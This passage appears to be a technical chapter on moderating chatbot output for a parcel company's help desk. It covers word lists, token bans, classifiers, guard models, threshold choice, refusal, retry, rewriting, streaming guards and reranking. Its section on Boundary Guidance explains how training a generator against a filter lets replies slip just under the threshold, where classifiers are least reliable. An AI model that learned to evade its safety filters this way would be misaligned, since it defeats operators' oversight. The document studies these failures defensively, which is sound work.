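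*From Guard Rails to Epic Fails* (Veale, 2024) describes WordFilter, a substring filter that the programmer Darius Kazemi wrote for automated Twitter accounts. It correctly blocks "bitchslap", but it also blocks "snigger", "homology" and "Scunthorpe". A British parcel company would soon notice the problem with place names, since it would have customers in Scunthorpe, Penistone and Cockermouth. The usual fix is a second list of permitted words that the software checks first. This works for town names, which the company can copy from a gazetteer, but not for words that have both a respectable and an obscene sense. Veale recalls the comedian George Carlin's point that "prick" is vulgar only in some contexts, and not when someone pricks a finger.

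### Insults made of permitted words

A longer list does little about the opposite error, which is letting through offensive text made of ordinary words. In 2018 the actress Roseanne Barr lost her television show over a tweet that called Valerie Jarrett, a Black former adviser to President Obama, the child of the Muslim Brotherhood and *Planet of the Apes*. Each word in the tweet is ordinary. An operator could add "apes" to its list, but then its chatbot couldn't discuss the film or the apes in a zoo.

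Kazemi ran into the same problem with one of his own accounts, which swapped names between newspaper headlines. It used only words that an editor had already approved. As Veale explains, it could still take a headline about how stunning the singer Yoona looked in "her red carpet dress" and replace her name with Bruce Willis's, which reads as a joke about transgender people. To prevent this, Kazemi added a rule against swapping names across genders. That rule concerns how words combine, so it can't be written as a word list.

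Word lists tend to grow after each embarrassment. In 2016 Coca-Cola invited the public to add captions to animated images and screened the captions with a long list, after trouble with pranksters the year before. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the app, which rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Few of the blocked words were offensive alone, but many could have been used in an insult. Coca-Cola was screening text written by people, but the same reasoning would apply to a list for screening a model's output.

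Veale concludes that short lists catch too little and long ones block too much, but he still thinks every program that learns from its users should have one. His example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up racial slurs from Twitter users within a day of its release in 2016. Even a naive filter would have caught those slurs. These views are compatible if the list is short and contains only words that nobody could want in the setting. Such a list takes almost no computation, and a better method can handle everything else.

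### Banning words during generation

An operator that can ban tokens can apply its word list while the model is still writing. In the earlier example, three tokens could follow "I am": "sorry" with a probability of 72.1%, "afraid" with 26.5% and "damn" with 1.3%. Banning "damn" splits its 1.3% between the other two in proportion to their probabilities, which raises "sorry" to 73.1% and "afraid" to 26.9%. The customer then gets a complete reply that the system doesn't need to block.

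Banning a word is difficult because tokens aren't words. A model's vocabulary may contain separate tokens for "damn", "Damn" and "damn" with a space in front, and the operator has to ban all of them. A rarer swear word may consist of two or three tokens that also occur in harmless words. If a vocabulary built "cockpit" from "cock" and "pit", banning the first token would prevent an airline's chatbot from writing "cockpit".

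Software can avoid this by banning the last piece of a swear word only when the earlier pieces come directly before it. But by then the generator has already written the first half, so a reply that would have been "That's complete bullshit" might end as "That's complete bull", which is still rude.

A token ban also acts before the rest of the sentence is written, so it can't make an exception for a quotation or title that only later words would reveal. An output filter can log every reply it stops, which lets staff look for mistakes. But a banned token never appears, so the operator doesn't learn how often the ban changed a reply or whether the change improved it.

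### Blocked words in deployed products

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, shipped with a list of 1,170 words it would not respond to or produce. According to NYU Tandon's *Banned*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at the university, found the list in 2021. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, which are codes computed from them. A hash doesn't reveal its word directly, but anyone can hash likely words and look for matches. Besides slurs, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there more to spare the company embarrassment than to protect users.

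Programmers have ordinary uses for many sensitive words. In the forum thread *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a developer in the fashion industry complained that age and gender are basic categories there and "entirely apolitical". Users blamed a banned word, which would fit what Dolan-Gavitt found, although the users' complaints don't prove it.

In late 2024 ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot could not write the name "David Mayer". It began a reply, then erased it and showed an error message. OpenAI said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name", according to the AI Incident Database. The Deccan Herald adds that the tool had flagged it for privacy protection. OpenAI soon restored the name, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain,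 still triggered the error.

Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps, and that developers could still get the names through OpenAI's programming interface. The check therefore probably sat outside the generator, as an output filter does. He added that many of the names belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. OpenAI has not said whether the tool used a plain list, but it behaved like one, since it blocked a name such as David Faber regardless of which David Faber was meant.

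The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a Chinese national standard for public generative AI services, took effect on November 1, 2025. Where a model runs on the user's own device, providers must review its output with "technologies such as keyword libraries" and update the libraries when the device is online. An appendix on assessing services describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least weekly. It sets a minimum of 200 keywords for each of eight risks, from inciting subversion to promoting violence or obscenity, and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums total only 2,500, so providers have wide discretion over the rest.

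The appendix is for reference, and the State Administration for Market Regulation classes the whole standard as recommended, so the 10,000 figure is official guidance, not a legal minimum. To limit overblocking, the appendix also recommends at least 500 test questions that a model should *not* refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, ethnicity and history. Used alone, a list of 10,000 mostly political keywords would probably block many answers on those subjects.

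### How a classifier arrives at a score

Where a word list looks for fixed strings, a classifier computes a number s from the whole text of a reply and converts it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For candidate C, the friendly reply about the "bloody parcel", s might be 0.85, which gives the earlier score of 0.70. During training, a program computes a penalty from this score and the label that an annotator gave the reply. The penalty is −ln(p) if the annotator called the reply unacceptable, and −ln(1 − p) otherwise. At 0.70 the penalty is 0.36 in the first case and 1.20 in the second. The program then adjusts the classifier's weights slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this many times.

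If seven of ten annotators object to a reply, the average penalty is lowest when p is 0.7. A well-trained classifier's score therefore estimates how often the annotators would object to text like this. It can learn that "As I already told you" is a bad sign, even though each word is harmless, if the annotators objected to such replies.

A classifier can't judge some replies without their context. "Yes, you are" is a good answer to a customer who asks whether she is on Thursday's delivery round, but an insult if she asks whether she is stupid. Giving the classifier the conversation helps only if the annotators also saw it when they labelled the training data, because otherwise the labels don't reflect the context.

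Including the customer's message can also skew the classifier's score. Abusive messages and rude replies probably occur together in training data, so the classifier may score a courteous reply higher just because the customer swore. An operator can test for this by checking whether the same courteous reply gets a much different score after an angry message than after a calm one.

### Guard models

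A guard model is a language model, so it gives its verdict on a conversation in words, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Software can use the probability of the token "unsafe" as a score. Ball and Haupt's *Don't Walk the Line* (2026) uses Meta's Llama Guard 2 in roughly this way, with a threshold of 0.5.

Most guard models have fixed categories that their developers chose before training, typically violence, sexual content, privacy and the planning of crimes. None of these covers a help desk that belittles a customer or recommends another courier, so such a guard would pass candidates A and D however accurate it was. Changing the categories takes a lot of work. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *NExT-Guard* that for guards that check text while the generator is still writing it, any change of policy means labelling the data and training the model again.

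Other guards read a written policy at run time. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) name two, DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, and say they are more flexible. The parcel company could give such a guard its one-page policy, examples included, and change the standard by editing the page. The guard might then stop candidate D, because the page forbids recommending other couriers. But the guard could also misread the policy. The three judges applying OpenAI's Model Spec agreed poorly with one another, which shows that this can happen with a long document.

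Researchers usually report a guard's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked texts that were unacceptable, and recall is the share of unacceptable texts that the guard blocked. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), often multiplied by 100. A guard needs both high precision and high recall to score well, since one that blocked everything would have perfect recall but poor precision.

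Two comparisons from the spring of 2026 give F1 scores for detecting harmful replies. Kavumba and colleagues collected published results on six sets of test replies, and Fang and colleagues reported results on three of the same six. Four widely used guards scored as follows:

| Guard model | Average over six sets (Kavumba and colleagues) | Worst and best of the six | Average over three sets (Fang and colleagues) |
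|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 62.3 | 44.2 and 86.3 | 57.8 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 70.5 | 45.2 and 89.8 | 58.7 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 78.1 | 57.6 and 87.6 | 73.4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 81.4 | 64.2 and 94.7 | 76.2 |

The best guard for finished text in the six-set comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, averaged 83.6.

The choice of test set matters about as much as the choice of guard. LlamaGuard3 scores nearly 90 on one set and 45 on another. The lower averages in the last column are almost entirely due to the choice of test sets. Averaged over just the three shared sets, Kavumba and colleagues' figures are within 1.5 points of Fang and colleagues' for all four guards.

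These test sets cover harm, such as help with crimes, rather than manners, so they are weak evidence of how well any of the guards would detect a sarcastic reply to a customer. Neither comparison includes gpt-oss-safeguard or DynaGuard, the guards that could take the parcel company's policy as input. To find out how well one of them works on tone, an operator has to label a few hundred of its own replies and test the guard on them.

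Guard models still share some of the weakness of word lists. Fang and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard's streaming version, which checks text as the generator produces it, can judge by isolated keywords instead of the whole context. Kavumba and colleagues tested guards on harmless replies that share vocabulary with dangerous requests. Streaming guards with 8 billion parameters wrongly stopped 4.5% to 5.4% of these replies, and a very small guard stopped 11.6%.

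### Detectors that disagree about hate speech

Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania tested whether systems from large AI companies agree on what counts as hate speech. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* summarises the results. They assembled 1.3 million sentences, each combining "all" or "some", a neutral name or slur for one of 125 groups, and a hateful phrase. Some sentences also called for excluding or harming the group. Seven systems judged them: dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Perspective API, and four general language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

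The systems often classified the same sentence in opposite ways. They agreed more on sentences about race, gender and sexual orientation than on those about groups defined by education, class or shared interests. Mistral's service was the most likely to label a sentence hate speech. A small share of the sentences were neutral or positive, including some that used a slur in praise, such as "All [slur] are great people". Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service labeled these harmful because of the slur, while the other systems tended to classify them by overall sentiment.

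Either treatment of the slur is defensible, since a bank would want the sentence stopped and a novelist might need it. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that any one system is wrong, and Fasching and Lelkes were still comparing the verdicts with human judgments. But an operator who changes moderation provider also changes its standard of acceptability, even if it keeps the same settings. The study used models from 2024 and sentences much simpler than a chatbot's usual output, so the size of the disagreement today is uncertain.

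### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let c be the cost of blocking an acceptable reply and m the cost of showing an unacceptable one, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a reply has a probability p of being unacceptable, showing it costs p × m on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × c. Blocking is cheaper when

p × m > (1 − p) × c

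which rearranges to

p > c / (c + m)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a wrongly blocked reply costs the parcel company £4, because the customer phones the help desk, and a rude reply that gets through costs it £80 in apologies and lost business, then m is 20 times c and the cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%. In a tool that helps novelists with dialogue, a lost line might matter four times as much as an unwanted curse, which would put the cutoff at 80%.

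With a cutoff of 4.8%, the parcel company would block candidate C, which scores 0.70, and the curt candidate A, which scores 0.35. It would also block candidate D, which recommends another courier and scores 0.05, but only by luck, because the classifier measures offensiveness and doesn't check for recommendations of other couriers. A cutoff this low blocks many slightly unusual replies, most of which are acceptable.

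The rule assumes that the score is the probability that the reply is unacceptable. Often it isn't, because developers tend to train classifiers on sets in which about half the examples are unacceptable, to include enough of them. In real traffic the share might be 0.5%. If the training set and real traffic differ in no other way, the correction is simple. The developer converts the score to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies by the real odds of 0.005/0.995, and converts the result back to a probability. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training set, but only about 0.045 to 1 in real traffic, which is a probability of 4.3%. That is below the cutoff of 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the company should show the reply. To apply this cutoff to the raw score, it would have to set the threshold at about 0.91. An operator who set it at 0.048 would block a vast number of harmless replies.

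### Why most blocks can be wrong

When unacceptable text is rare, even an accurate filter can block more good text than bad. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000,000 replies, 0.5% of them unacceptable, and the filter catches 90% of those but wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones. It then blocks 4,500 unacceptable replies and 19,900 good ones, so about 82% of its blocks are wrong.

| | Blocked | Shown |
|---|---|---|
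| 5,000 unacceptable replies | 4,500 | 500 |
| 995,000 acceptable replies | 19,900 | 975,100 |

The filter blocks 24,400 replies, but only 18% of them are bad. Good replies outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1, so even with a small error rate on good replies, the filter wrongly blocks far more of them than there are bad replies in total.

This also makes published F1 scores a misleading guide to performance on live traffic. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad replies, this filter would have an F1 score of 94, but on the million real replies its score is 31. The filter's error rates on good and bad replies are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the proportion of bad replies.

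Whether the filter is worth having also depends on how bad each error is. If a rude reply is 20 times as bad as a wrong block, running no filter does as much harm as 100,000 wrong blocks. Running it does as much harm as 29,900, made up of the 19,900 wrong blocks and 500 missed rude replies counted 20 times each. The company should then keep the filter, even though more than four in five of its blocks are mistakes. If the two errors are equally bad, the filter does more harm than good, with 20,400 errors against 5,000 without it. The filter reduces total harm only if a rude reply is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a wrong block.

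Reducing wrong blocks helps more here than catching the last few rude replies. Perfect recall would add 500 correct blocks, whereas halving the error rate on good replies would spare 9,950 customers a needless refusal. Ball and Haupt mention a system that sends uncertain cases from its first classifier to a second one. Suppose the parcel company ran all 24,400 blocked replies through a second classifier with the same error rates, and blocked only those that both flagged. If the classifiers' mistakes were unrelated, wrong blocks would fall from 19,900 to 398, while misses would rise from 500 to 950. Counting one miss as 20 wrong blocks, the total harm would fall by about a third. In practice, two classifiers often make mistakes on the same sentences, particularly if developers trained them on similar labels, so the real gain would be smaller.

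### Training a generator to avoid borderline text

A filter that applies the cutoff has its highest expected loss on replies right at the cutoff. With c at 1 and m at 20, showing a reply that has a 1% chance of being unacceptable has an expected loss of 0.2, and blocking one that has a 99% chance has an expected loss of 0.01. A reply at the cutoff of 1/21 has an expected loss of about 0.95 whether the filter shows or blocks it.

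Ball and Haupt prove a general version of this. Let U₀(t) be the value of showing a text with score t, and U₁(t) the value of blocking it. They assume that as the score rises, showing never becomes more valuable and blocking never becomes less valuable, and that the operator has set the threshold τ where the two values are equal. Below τ the system shows the text, which is worth at least as much as showing a text at τ. Above τ the system blocks the text, and the same argument applies. The system's value is therefore lowest at the threshold.

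The theorem matters for developers who train a generator to get past a filter. A common method penalises the generator whenever the filter stops a reply. This pushes the reply's score just under the threshold but no further. A chatbot trained this way might tone down an insult until the classifier barely passed it. Its replies would collect near the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable.

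Ball and Haupt's alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards distance from the threshold. The generator's reward for a reply is

R = u + |t − 0.5|

where u is a reward model's score for helpfulness and t the guard's score. Unlike the other methods here, it changes the generator's weights. The second term rewards clearly unacceptable text as much as clearly acceptable text, on the reasoning that the filter will easily catch the former. A blocked reply is no use to a customer, however, and the first term is there to favour replies that are.

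They trained four generators of different sizes on 7,880 prompts, which included everyday requests, harmful questions and attempts to get round a model's restrictions. Llama Guard 2 was the filter in both training and testing. GPT-4.1 then graded what users would see from 0 to 3 for harmfulness and from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. A blocked reply counted as harmless but useless.

| Generator | Harmfulness, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
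|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27, 0.17 | 2.13, 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19, 0.04 | 2.72, 2.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07, 0.04 | 2.63, 2.66 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14, 0.03 | 2.77, 2.71 |

The training moved replies away from the threshold. On the prompts meant to get round restrictions, 97% of the smallest generator's replies scored below 0.1 or above 0.9 after training, up from 80%. Harmfulness fell for all four generators. The gains in helpfulness were small, and statistically significant only for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma.

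Further tests by Ball and Haupt weaken the case for the threshold term. Training the generators on the helpfulness score alone produced most of the improvement, and adding the threshold term clearly helped only Gemma. Training on the threshold term alone worked about as well or better for the three larger generators, but it made the smallest refuse almost everything. When a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded those generators, it still rated only the largest as both safer and more helpful. On openly harmful questions, the three larger generators became less helpful under the combined reward. Each result comes from a single training run.

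The fixed value of 0.5 is a further weakness. The theorem requires a threshold at which showing and blocking are worth the same, and for an operator like the parcel company that threshold is a probability of 1/21. Rewarding distance from 0.5 would then push some replies the wrong way. A reply with a true probability of 10% earns more reward by moving down towards 1/21, where the company would lose most.

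The quality of the filter also matters. Training on the threshold term with a much smaller guard, ShieldGemma-2B, cut Qwen2.5-7B's helpfulness from 2.99 to 2.10. Ball and Haupt warn that if a classifier is confidently wrong about some kind of text, the generator may learn to produce more of it. Nobody has yet tried Boundary Guidance on manners, but this seems a real danger there. Many classifiers would give a low score to a belittling remark in clean language, so a generator trained against one of them would get nearly the full threshold reward for "As I already told you, read the tracking page."

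## Handling flagged text: refuse, retry, rewrite or stop midway

When a filter blocks a reply, the simplest option to program is showing the customer a fixed message instead. With more work, the software can generate another reply or have a model edit the first one. All three options require the complete reply before the customer sees any of it, but many chat products display text as it is generated. In those products, a filter can often only cut the reply off partway through.

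### Refusing or changing the subject

Xu and colleagues tested refusal in detail in 2020. A chatbot wrote a reply, and a classifier then checked both that reply and the user's message. If it flagged either, the software sent a substitute. One substitute was a canned reply, which began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thanked the user for talking. The other changed the subject to a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087 safe ones. The substitute then became part of the conversation history, so that the chatbot could respond sensibly to the user's next message.

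The changes of subject could be abrupt. When one user said he made fun of old people, the chatbot invited him to discuss the musician Gary Numan. Without the filter, it had agreed that old people are gross.

To measure safety, the researchers had people rate replies in 180 conversations designed to provoke a chatbot. To measure engagement, they showed people pairs of ordinary conversations, one with the filter and one without, and asked which chatbot they would rather have a long conversation with. The filters in these tests always changed the subject instead of using the canned reply.

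| System | Provoked replies rated acceptable | Changes of subject in ordinary chat | Share preferring it to the unfiltered chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.0% | none | n/a |
| General safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% | 45% |
| Classifier also trained on attempts to provoke chatbots | 94.4% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Classifier for sensitive topics, such as politics | 73.3% | 8.0% | 37% |

Only the 37% differs significantly from an even split. Xu and colleagues concluded that a good safety classifier makes a chatbot much safer without making it less engaging. However, the best of these filters changed the subject about once in 330 ordinary replies, so the people comparing conversations hardly ever saw it happen. The result shows that a filter does little damage when it rarely triggers, but it is much weaker evidence of how users feel when one does.

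A separate experiment compared the two substitutes using chatbots trained to produce them without a filter. The chatbot with the canned reply won 40% of its comparisons with the original. The one that changed the subject won 46%, a shortfall that could be due to chance. Training also worked less well than filtering. The chatbot trained to change the subject gave acceptable replies to 75.6% of the provocations, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier was used as a filter.

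Neither substitute would suit the parcel company, because its customers want their parcels and don't want to discuss an unrelated topic. A better canned reply would link to the tracking page and offer to connect the customer with a member of staff. The company should also stop checking the customer's message, or at least not refuse because of that check, since a customer who swears about a lost parcel still needs to know where it is.

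Even a well-written refusal leaves the question unanswered. In the earlier example, each of the 19,900 wrongly blocked customers would get a refusal instead of a good answer.

### Retrying until a reply passes

The generator could often have written something acceptable, so the software can simply draw again. Let p(y) be the probability that the generator writes reply y, and let Z be the pass rate, which is the total probability of all replies that pass the filter. A passing reply y may reach the customer on the first draw, with probability p(y), or on the second, after one failure, with probability (1 − Z) × p(y), and so on. Adding these up gives

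p(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = p(y) / Z

Retrying samples from the generator's own distribution, restricted to replies that pass the filter. It divides each passing reply's probability by the same number, so their relative odds don't change.

Suppose that for one message the generator writes B, the good reply, half the time. It writes D, which recommends another courier, 20% of the time, the curt A 10%, and the obscene C 20%. A filter that stops only C has a pass rate of 0.8. If the system retries until a reply passes, B's share rises to 62.5%, D's to 25% and A's to 12.5%. The customer is more likely to get a good answer, but also more likely to get a bad one that the filter misses. This effect is larger when the pass rate is low. At a pass rate of 0.1, if the generator writes a bad reply only 2% of the time and the filter misses it, that reply will reach 20% of customers.

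If each draw passes the filter with probability Z, the average number of draws needed is 1/Z, which is 1.25 when Z is 0.8 and 10 when Z is 0.1. An operator therefore needs to cap the number of draws and have the software send a canned reply if they all fail. With a cap of K draws, the chance of that is (1 − Z)^K.

| Pass rate Z | Average draws without a cap | Average draws with a cap of three | Chance that all three fail |
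|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.24 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.75 | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.71 | 72.9% |

The cap on retries doesn't distort the mix of passing replies that customers see, because a draw that passes comes from the same restricted distribution whichever attempt produced it.

An operator can't estimate the average number of draws from the overall pass rate, because the pass rate Z varies by message. Suppose 99 messages in 100 have a pass rate of 0.98 and the other has a pass rate of 0.01. About 97% of first draws pass, but without a cap on retries the average is two draws per message, and the one difficult message accounts for half of them. Such a message might be a customer's request for a copy of his own complaint, which contains a swear word. Every faithful reply contains the word, so a filter that ignores context will block them all.

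Retrying also depends on the new reply differing from the flagged one, so it achieves little at a temperature of zero. Each retry also makes the customer wait for another full reply. The software can avoid that wait by requesting several replies at once, but then it has to generate as many candidates as a reranker would.

If retrying usually works, the operator can use a stricter filter. The parcel company calculated its cutoff of 4.8% by assuming that a wrongly blocked reply costs £4. If the customer gets a good reply a few seconds later and doesn't need to phone, the cost might be 40p, and the same formula gives a cutoff of 0.5%. But a stricter filter lowers the pass rate, so the company would have to check how many more retries the new cutoff causes.

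### Rewriting the reply

Two failures in a row suggest that the pass rate for this message is low and that a third draw will probably fail too. Editing the text may then work better. The oldest method, which *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) calls Delete, removes every word on a fixed list. It works on candidate C, which becomes "No idea where your parcel is, but I'll check!" But it would also turn "We don't run a crap service" into "We don't run a service".

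To avoid such gaps, software can mask the offending words and have a model fill in the blanks. Nuthakki, Teja and Mishra (2025) found the words with a list and masked them to reduce their influence on the new text. A third option is to give a language model the whole reply and ask it to rephrase. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared deletion and rephrasing, but not masking, on Tatar, a language with little training data. It reports that prompted commercial models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.3, were the strongest baselines, ahead of deletion and a smaller model adapted for the task. The prompt was in English because language models follow English instructions more reliably.

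Researchers call the task of rewriting offensive text to make it inoffensive text detoxification. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), a competition in 15 languages, scored each system on whether its rewrites were inoffensive, kept the original content and were fluent. All three measures are necessary because each is easy to satisfy alone. A system could preserve content perfectly by returning an insult unchanged, or be fluent and inoffensive by always writing "Have a nice day".

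A high score for preserved meaning is weaker evidence for a chatbot than it looks. The competition's inputs were single sentences, and *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) explains that the rules covered only explicit toxicity, meaning obscene or offensive words around some neutral content. Candidate C fits that description well, but candidate A doesn't, because its rudeness is implied. A faithful paraphrase of A, such as "As I mentioned, the tracking page has this information", still blames the customer for asking, and a faithful paraphrase of D still recommends another courier. In both cases, the rewrite has to remove some of the meaning but keep the facts. If "on today's van" becomes "on its way", the reply is just as polite but less useful, and a second acceptability check won't detect the loss.

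Rewriting can also remove too much of a person's style. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that current techniques can suppress legitimate dialect, mixing of languages and expressions of identity, and that methods which work in English often do worse in languages with less data. It calls for tests that measure both how much toxicity a system removes and how well it preserves style and cultural content. Losing style matters more in a writing tool whose users want their own voice than at a help desk with a house style.

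*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish language models and Guard, a program that sits between the models and their users. When Guard works on complete replies, it checks each one with word lists and with classifiers for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression. If a reply fails any check, Guard can prompt the model to revise or remove the offending passage, then repeat the checks and show the new text only if it passes. An operator can choose to show a fixed message instead of attempting a repair.

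A repair prompt can succeed where plain retrying fails, because changing the instructions raises the pass rate. It also requires at least one more generation and one more round of checks. Guard as a whole was 94% accurate on a test suite of 1,600 items, and Kocoń and colleagues say it cut unsafe replies by roughly a factor of ten. They don't report how often repairs succeed or how much of the original meaning they preserve.

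The verbal aggression classifier, the closest of the three to a test of manners, was also the weakest. Its precision was 0.64 and its recall 0.68, so more than a third of the texts it flagged were not aggressive. The report also gives an F1 score of 0.76, but these precision and recall figures imply 0.66. About a quarter of the test texts were aggressive. Aggression is much rarer in ordinary traffic, so most of the repairs the classifier triggered there would be unnecessary. An unnecessary repair does less harm than an unnecessary refusal if the new version is as good as the original.

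### Checking text while the generator writes

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes two additional errors that come with streaming, which is the display of text as the generator produces it. A filter can stop a reply that would have stayed acceptable, or it can stop a bad reply only after the user has seen the bad part. For example, a reply that begins "As I already" might continue "told you, read the tracking page" or "have your address, I can book a new delivery". A filter that stops the reply after "already" will sometimes block a helpful answer, but one that waits may let the customer read the insult.

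An operator can check the whole reply at once, each sentence or each token. The table compares these options for a 200-token reply made up of 20-token sentences. It uses generation times that Kavumba and colleagues measured, which were 9.8 milliseconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters and 99.2 for one with 70 billion. It leaves out the time the check itself takes.

| What the software checks | Wait for the first words, 8B generator | Wait for the first words, 70B generator | Options after a flag |
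|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reply | 2.0 seconds | 19.8 seconds | Refuse, retry or rewrite |
| Each sentence | 0.2 seconds | 2.0 seconds | Stop, leaving earlier sentences on screen |
| Each token | 0.01 seconds | 0.1 seconds | Stop, perhaps in the middle of a sentence |

The last word arrives at about the same time in all three cases, so the only disadvantage to the customer of buffering the whole reply is that they can't start reading early.

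When PLLuM's Guard streams a reply, it holds back tokens until a sentence is complete, checks the sentence and releases it if it passes. At the first violation it ends the reply and sends a refusal. Kocoń and colleagues disabled the repair step in this mode because a repair might need to change earlier sentences that the user may already have read. An app could delete text from the screen, as ChatGPT did when it erased replies containing the name David Mayer, but by then the user has seen it.

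Many insults also fit within a single sentence, but some span several. The two sentences in "Have you tried the tracking page? Most people manage it." are harmless separately but rude together. The check can catch this only if it covers the earlier sentences along with the new one.

### Guards that score every token

Token-by-token guards shorten the delay, but they have to judge fragments. Kavumba and colleagues trained their guard, StreamGuard, to predict how a reply will turn out. For many of the fragments in their training data, they had four language models write 16 continuations in total, scored each finished version with a separate guard and used the average score as the training target. If 4 of the 16 continuations of "As I already" scored 1 and the rest 0, the fragment's target would be 0.25. Learning to predict these averages lets StreamGuard stop a reply before the bad part appears.

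Of 813 harmful replies, the largest StreamGuard model stopped 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. The corresponding version of Qwen3Guard, which looks for the point where a reply has already become unsafe, stopped 89.9% on time and missed 7.9%. A stop counted as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence, so a user watching the text appear could still have read most of that sentence. The first harmful sentence was the opening sentence in 91% of the replies, so the test provides little evidence about replies that start well and turn bad later.

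StreamGuard models took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, always less than either generator took to write a token. A guard this fast can run while the generator writes and stop the next token before it reaches the screen. A slower guard lets extra tokens appear before the reply stops, about two if each decision takes 2.3 times as long as writing a token.

HaloGuard 2.0, from the company Astroware AI, is a much smaller model. Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token, but this figure divides the time for one step among the 64 conversations that the guard checks at once. Each verdict still takes 22 to 24 milliseconds, which is fast enough for the 70-billion-parameter generator but more than twice as slow as the smaller generator.

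Across six test sets, HaloGuard wrongly stopped 14.3% of the acceptable replies and missed 19.5% of the harmful ones. The tests contain many borderline replies, so HaloGuard would probably stop far fewer acceptable replies at a help desk. These figures aren't comparable with StreamGuard's miss rate, which comes from a different test.

A streaming guard can score well using only the user's question, without evaluating the reply. This was possible with an early version of HaloGuard because 98% of the harmful replies in its first training set were harmful from their first token. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs of replies to the same question, one safe throughout and one that turned harmful partway. It stopped only the harmful reply in 13.9% of the pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in the rest. When it stopped a harmful reply, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm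 began. A rudeness classifier could similarly base its score on an angry customer's message instead of the reply.

The researchers trained a second, corrected version on matched pairs and released an average of the two versions' weights. This raised the F1 score from 72.8 to 83.6, about level with the best guards that wait for the complete reply. In an earlier round of the work, however, the averaged model caught only 47.6% of the replies that turned harmful midway, while the corrected version alone caught 72.6%.

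Fang and colleagues found that two other guards, Qwen3Guard's streaming version and SCM, also often stopped replies well before anything harmful appeared. They had people mark the first harmful word in 300 replies and compared it with where each guard intervened. Their own system, NExT-Guard, intervened closer to the words people had marked. It takes an existing guard built for complete replies and monitors its internal activity, typically 32 features that respond more strongly to unsafe text than to safe text. This method doesn't require anyone to label individual tokens.

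NExT-Guard averaged an F1 score of 84.3 on three sets of replies, against 77.0 for the best rival streaming guard. All of that lead came from one set, where it scored 88.8 and the rival scored 63.7. On the other two, it was level or slightly behind. Fang and colleagues give no figures for delay.

All three guards target harmful content, and HaloGuard's policy explicitly classifies merely rude replies as safe. An operator that wants to stream polite text would have to train a guard on its own standard or run an ordinary classifier on each sentence.

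The parcel company can avoid the problem because its replies are short. Candidate B has about 15 tokens, which even the slower generator writes in 1.5 seconds, so the company can hold back the whole reply and retry or repair it if necessary. Holding back the whole reply is harder to justify in a tutoring app whose explanations run to several hundred tokens. The app's operator could instead hold back one sentence at a time, which delays the start by about two seconds and prevents students from seeing part of an insult.

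## Reranking sampled candidates with an auxiliary model

A system that holds back each reply until it is complete can generate several at once and choose among them. The simplest method is best-of-N. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the system draws N candidates independently for the same prompt, a reward model scores each one together with the prompt, and the system shows the candidate with the highest score. The reward model needs the prompt for the same reason that a classifier does.

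### How selection changes the odds

In the earlier retry example, the generator wrote the good reply (B) 50% of the time, the reply recommending another courier (D) 20%, the curt reply (A) 10% and the obscene reply (C) 20%. The reward model's scores, which are invented for this example, rank them B, D, A, C from best to worst. With four candidates, the system shows C only if all four are C, a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. It shows A if every candidate is A or C and at least one is A, a probability of 0.3⁴ − 0.2⁴, or 0.65%.

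| Candidate | Single draw | Retrying until a filter passes | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, acceptable | 50% | 62.5% | 93.75% |
| D, unwanted by the operator | 20% | 25% | 5.44% |
| A, impolite | 10% | 12.5% | 0.65% |
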